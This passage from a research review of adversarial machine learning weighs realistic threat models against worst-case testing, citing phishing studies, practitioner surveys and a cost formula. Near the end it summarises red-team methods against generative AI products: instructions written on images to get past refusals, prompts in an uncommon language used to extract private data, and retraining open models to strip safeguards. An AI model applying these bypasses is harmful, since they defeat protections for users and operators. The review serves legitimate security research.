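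These ratings probably exaggerate the danger of a typical evasive page. Most of the hundreds of pages Sigma supplied were poorly made, but the researchers considered 13 of the 18 they chose hard or moderately hard to recognise as phishing. Agreeing with such a vague statement is also much weaker evidence of danger than typing in a password. Everyone saw the pages in the same order, with the most convincing first, so ratings may have fallen towards the end because the pages were worse or because people grew more suspicious. Without ordinary phishing pages for comparison, the study cannot show whether the evasive tricks made any difference.

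In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 470 people in the United States, who knew that the study was about phishing. Each participant judged seven genuine pages and eight phishing pages. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four real evasive pages from the 100 in the 2023 paper, and four that the researchers had altered to get past their own detector.

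| Phishing pages | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |
| Altered by the researchers: spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers: footer images, visible password or new background | 50–56% |

Participants missed significantly fewer of the real evasive pages (37%) than of the ordinary ones (49%), so a phisher who uses such tricks might lose about a quarter of the potential victims. The tricks would still gain the phisher victims overall if they raised the share of pages that get past the detector by more than about a third (49 ÷ 37 ≈ 1.32).

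That calculation holds only if the tricks caused the difference, which is uncertain. The ordinary pages came from a collection released in 2018, while the evasive ones dated from 2022 and imitated only eight of the fifteen brands. The phishers who made the evasive pages may have been less careful. Participants also saw no web addresses, and they were on their guard because Yuan and colleagues had warned them, in order to measure how well people can do at best. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the unwarned participants in the earlier study gave unreliable answers. Draganovic and colleagues gave no warning in that study because real victims seldom expect phishing.

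Both studies support Apruzzese's view that fooling a model is only part of a successful attack. They also show that a trick that is easy to make can put visitors off, a drawback the 2023 paper leaves out of its phishing case study. A computed change too small to see would avoid this drawback, which is an advantage of the attacks he considers unlikely.

Phishers may not need one, though. Replacing a page's whole background is a large change, but it made no significant difference to how often people recognised the page as phishing, and only 3 of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed on such pages mentioned it. A phisher could fool both the visitor and at least the detector in that experiment by changing something that people tend to ignore.

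## Do other researchers accept the argument?

Many researchers agree with Apruzzese that their field has drifted away from real attacks. The most serious objections come from people who test defences. They argue that a defence that stops only weak or poorly informed attackers may not work at all, and that its owner may not find out until a better attacker arrives.

### Testing against the worst case

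In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle from nineteenth-century cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defender may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by sending queries. For example, if a defender adds the same secret numbers to every output of a model, an attacker who can predict the normal output can recover the secret by subtracting the normal output from the altered one.

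Experience supports this caution, since other researchers soon broke most proposed defences against adversarial examples. Some defences only distort the model's gradients, which makes standard gradient-based attacks fail but leaves the adversarial examples in place. An attacker who knows about the distortion can find them with queries or a different loss function. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrates attacks on seven published defences. It recommends that every threat model grant the attacker at least query access and knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm.

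The same paper argues that a defence does not make a model more robust by slowing an attack from one second to ten. Apruzzese and colleagues, however, hold that the purpose of security is to raise the attacker's cost. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a defence that adds weeks of skilled work might deter attackers even if one that adds nine seconds of computing would not.

Carlini and colleagues also want worst-case tests for reasons unrelated to attackers. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. Someone who tests a self-driving car's vision for this reason can ignore Apruzzese's questions about attackers' motives and costs.

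On other points, they come close to Apruzzese's position. They suspect few people would profit from making self-driving cars misread road signs, an example researchers often use. They also admit that attacks limited to tiny pixel changes do not match real threats well, but they defend studying these attacks because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too. This is plausible for a model on its own, but other parts of a system may stop an attacker from exploiting the weakness.

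A reviewer warned Apruzzese and colleagues against defences that depend on secrecy, but thought it reasonable to design a defence against attackers who can only send queries. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that every defence would ideally withstand an attacker with perfect knowledge, but that stopping a weaker, likely attacker is still useful.

A defender cannot know how long an attacker will stay ignorant, which is a problem for this reply. The researchers who attacked Chrome's phishing filter started with no knowledge and worked out the model from its outputs. The 2023 paper also cites Song and Mittal, who studied attacks that reveal whether a person's data was used in training. They found that perfect knowledge gave attackers a much smaller advantage than earlier researchers had estimated. Worst-case testing is therefore the better way to find out whether a defence works. But it doesn't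 show which attacks a company should defend against first, which is mostly what Apruzzese's cost argument is about.

### The exchange with Sophos

Researchers and practitioners argued publicly about priorities while the 2023 paper was being prepared. On 22 July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not a first priority there. He attached a picture contrasting the simple malware detector researchers imagine with the complicated pipeline of a real one. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, a pioneer of gradient-based attacks, tended to agree, but thought an automated search could still find blind spots in complex systems if it tried realistic changes to program files.

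Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why he should prioritise such attacks when many more common ones already got past detectors. Biggio answered that defences are meant to make attacks harder, and that people should know that models do not learn what we expect them to. Berlin replied that cybercrime is a business, and argued that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern, not computing an adversarial example. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool. Biggio said he had wanted to show that some approaches, such as deep learning on a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, and had never thought of beating a complete antivirus product.

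Apruzzese and colleagues, who reproduce the thread in an appendix, think that the words "at scale" explain the disagreement and that each side is right about the attackers it had in mind. Sophos worries about attackers who operate in bulk, while researchers usually imagine a subtle attacker. Berlin's reasoning also doesn't fit the paper's title well, because if the computation is cheap, its cost is not what keeps criminals from using gradients.

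Biggio had some evidence for his point about blind spots. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), the slides for a talk at the RAID security conference, describes a 2021 attack that adds pieces of harmless programs to malware, tests many variants and keeps the best. It uses no gradients. To Biggio's surprise, it also got past some commercial products on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many companies' antivirus software. This does not settle Berlin's bet, which was about how long an attack would keep working once criminals used it widely.

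Biggio's slides end with a view of systems close to that of Apruzzese and Sophos, though they mention neither. He writes that attacks on machine learning seemed a toy or academic issue at first, that securing models in isolation is hard, and that researchers should also make whole systems resilient. He still wants defenders to anticipate attacks.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already recommended borrowing methods from systems security, partly because defenders often cannot tell an attack from an unusual but innocent input. Researchers in the 2023 phishing study later faced the same problem and had to identify deliberate evasion by eye.

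### What practitioners report

Apruzzese based his 2021 ranking of attackers' powers on reasoning about how organisations install detectors. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* adds survey data from many industries. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and her colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their models. The team compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training), evasion, copying a model, and two ways of extracting information about training data.

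| What outsiders can do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Send inputs and see the outputs, but nothing more | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Send inputs without seeing the outputs | 7.4% |
| Send inputs and inspect the model itself | 4.1% |

Another quarter of the respondents left at least one of the questions about access unanswered.

The figures support the complaint that research assumes attackers know too much, because evasion with perfect knowledge of the model was possible in only 4.1% of cases. The share rises to 34.6% if the attacker does not need to see inside the model. Oracle access is therefore fairly common, even if it is hard to obtain against the intrusion detectors that Apruzzese studied in 2021. The 7.4% of models that take inputs from outsiders without showing them the outputs resemble his invisible systems.

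Grosse and colleagues found that all six attacks were possible against some of the models, though not always on the scale that researchers assume. In 13 of 16 poisoning studies, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. Few respondents took a share in that range from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and they usually took either none of their data or a large part of it from there. The survey did support the assumption that victims adapt models made by someone else, who could have planted a backdoor. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) did this, but only 12 of 32 backdoor studies examined it.

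The survey's criticism of query numbers is less convincing. Most of the evasion attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, but these attacks also work where the limit is higher or where there is none. By the survey's figures, about 24% of the models allow at least 1,000 queries and about 29% allow at least 100. Grosse and colleagues make the same point about attacks that copy models. They also advise researchers not to count on unlimited queries, since a company can easily add a limit, although it could remove one just as easily.

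These answers cover only the access that practitioners know about, so the real exposure may be greater. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not restrict access measurably more than others did. Many of the restrictions may therefore exist for business reasons and disappear when the business changes.

Surveys of attitudes support the cost argument much less than Berlin's informed refusal does, because people who have never considered a threat have not judged it to be small. Apruzzese and colleagues cite several such surveys to show that practitioners give attacks on machine learning a low priority. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies, most of which did not know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning. Only six were ready to assign staff to building models that resist attacks. A year later, Boenisch and colleagues found that many developers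 had never thought about securing their models.

The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It covered 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. It included two questions about background in security, and on both, people with that background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035). A background in machine learning made no clear difference. Neither result for security would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons in the paper's table. If the pattern is real, it counts slightly against Apruzzese's argument, because the people best able to judge the threat worry more about it.

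### Do companies need robust models?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) go further than Apruzzese, who asks researchers to study more realistic attackers. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, they advise most companies against paying for a robust model, one that an attacker cannot easily fool. Training such a model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

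They express the choice in a short formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy a company loses by switching to the robust model. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If all mistakes cost the same and training is free, the robust model is worth having only when:

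z < A × p

If the company's current model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company should give up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

Mistakes rarely cost the same, however. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may vanish abroad and the loss may be many times larger than on an ordinary bad loan. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation becomes:

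z < rpA ÷ (1 − p + rp)

For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, this gives:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary mistake | Accuracy the robust model must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | the same | 94.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 86.3% |
| 1% | 100 times | 47.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 94.06% |

A company that often faces very costly attacks should therefore accept a much worse model. The advice to most companies holds only if attacks are rare or cost them little. Apruzzese says roughly the same about sophisticated attacks, so the formula is not independent evidence for his argument.

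Raff and colleagues agree with Apruzzese more directly about systems. They recommend looking first for protection outside the model, such as cryptographic signatures that can reveal whether someone has tampered with training data. They reserve robust models for cases where an attack is realistic and no simpler remedy exists.

### Calls for collaboration and shared code

Two of the 2023 paper's four recommendations are about how researchers and companies work. Apruzzese and colleagues want companies to give academics clear rules for testing their products, for example through bug-bounty programmes, and to assign staff to answer researchers' requests. They also want researchers to publish their code in a "just culture", in which colleagues treat mistakes as something to learn from. Only half of the 88 papers they reviewed had released code. They praise the developers of DeepSec, a platform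 for testing attacks and defences, for releasing their code, because this helped others find errors in the published evaluation.

Microsoft has since published the methods of its AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, and has released its testing software, PyRIT, as open source. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that companies keep many leading language models closed and change them without notice. An outsider who repeats an experiment may be testing a different model, and cannot tell which part of the product stopped an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues had described the same problem with Google Translate in 2023.

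### Language models, copied models and cheaper expertise

Microsoft's red team found that Apruzzese's argument also applies to chatbots and similar products. The team had tested more than 100 of them by October 2024. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The paper reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both pictures and text usually refused harmful requests sent as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image.

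Another operation fits the complaint that researchers study models in isolation. The testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, tricked the product into writing a script that ran those functions, and used the script to extract private data.

This is evidence about professional testers, who chose their methods partly because they expected real attackers to prefer simple ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for that expectation. They give no success rates that would allow a comparison with gradient-based attacks. They also overstate the phishing study's result by saying the 100 pages evaded the detector, when the detector was only uncertain about them.

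Rando and colleagues suggest another reason why attackers of language models seldom use gradients. An image attack can adjust each pixel slightly, but text consists of separate words, and "make the model say something harmful" is hard to turn into a loss function. They found in 2025 that people still devised better attacks on language models than optimisation did, whereas optimisation did better against image classifiers. A tester who wants the worst case for a language model may therefore also have to try handwritten prompts, so both sides of the older dispute would recommend much the same test.

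But they disagree with Apruzzese about the remedy. They accept studies of messy real attacks when the possible harm is clear. To make scientific progress, they recommend working on narrow, well-defined problems, even artificial ones, because researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving the larger ones. The paper also repeats co-author Carlini's earlier warning that complicated, opaque safeguards protect users but prevent outsiders from testing how secure a product is.

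Some assumptions about attackers that seemed unrealistic for an intrusion detector are now realistic for open models. Anyone who downloads an open model has perfect knowledge of its parameters and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that perfect knowledge is easy to get when a system is open.

Attacks that need many queries can also be realistic. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly warned about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. They accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among developers, used intermediaries to hide their identity and switched to another route when one was blocked. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called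 a similar White House accusation "pure slander".

If the accusation is true, it contradicts any general rule that real attackers cannot send many queries. A spam filter's owner can treat thousands of rapid queries as suspicious, but an AI company sells answers, so it has to tell copiers from legitimate customers. The case still fits the cost argument. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost, so a rational competitor might pay for millions of queries.

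The cost argument is more vulnerable to a fall in the price of expertise. The 2023 paper treats attackers' use of machine learning as a separate subject and leaves it out. But Berlin was calm mainly because attackers need expensive engineering to build a flexible tool, and AI that writes software makes that engineering cheaper. Microsoft's team already uses PyRIT to automate part of its attacks, and in one exercise the team combined a language model with speech software to build an automated telephone-style scammer.

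Even a moderate fall in costs could change an attacker's choice. In the invented phishing campaign discussed earlier, the cheap trick cost $100 and brought in $2,000, while the optimised attack cost $9,000 and brought in $6,000. If AI reduced both costs by the same proportion, the optimised attack would become more profitable than the cheap trick once costs had fallen by about 55%.
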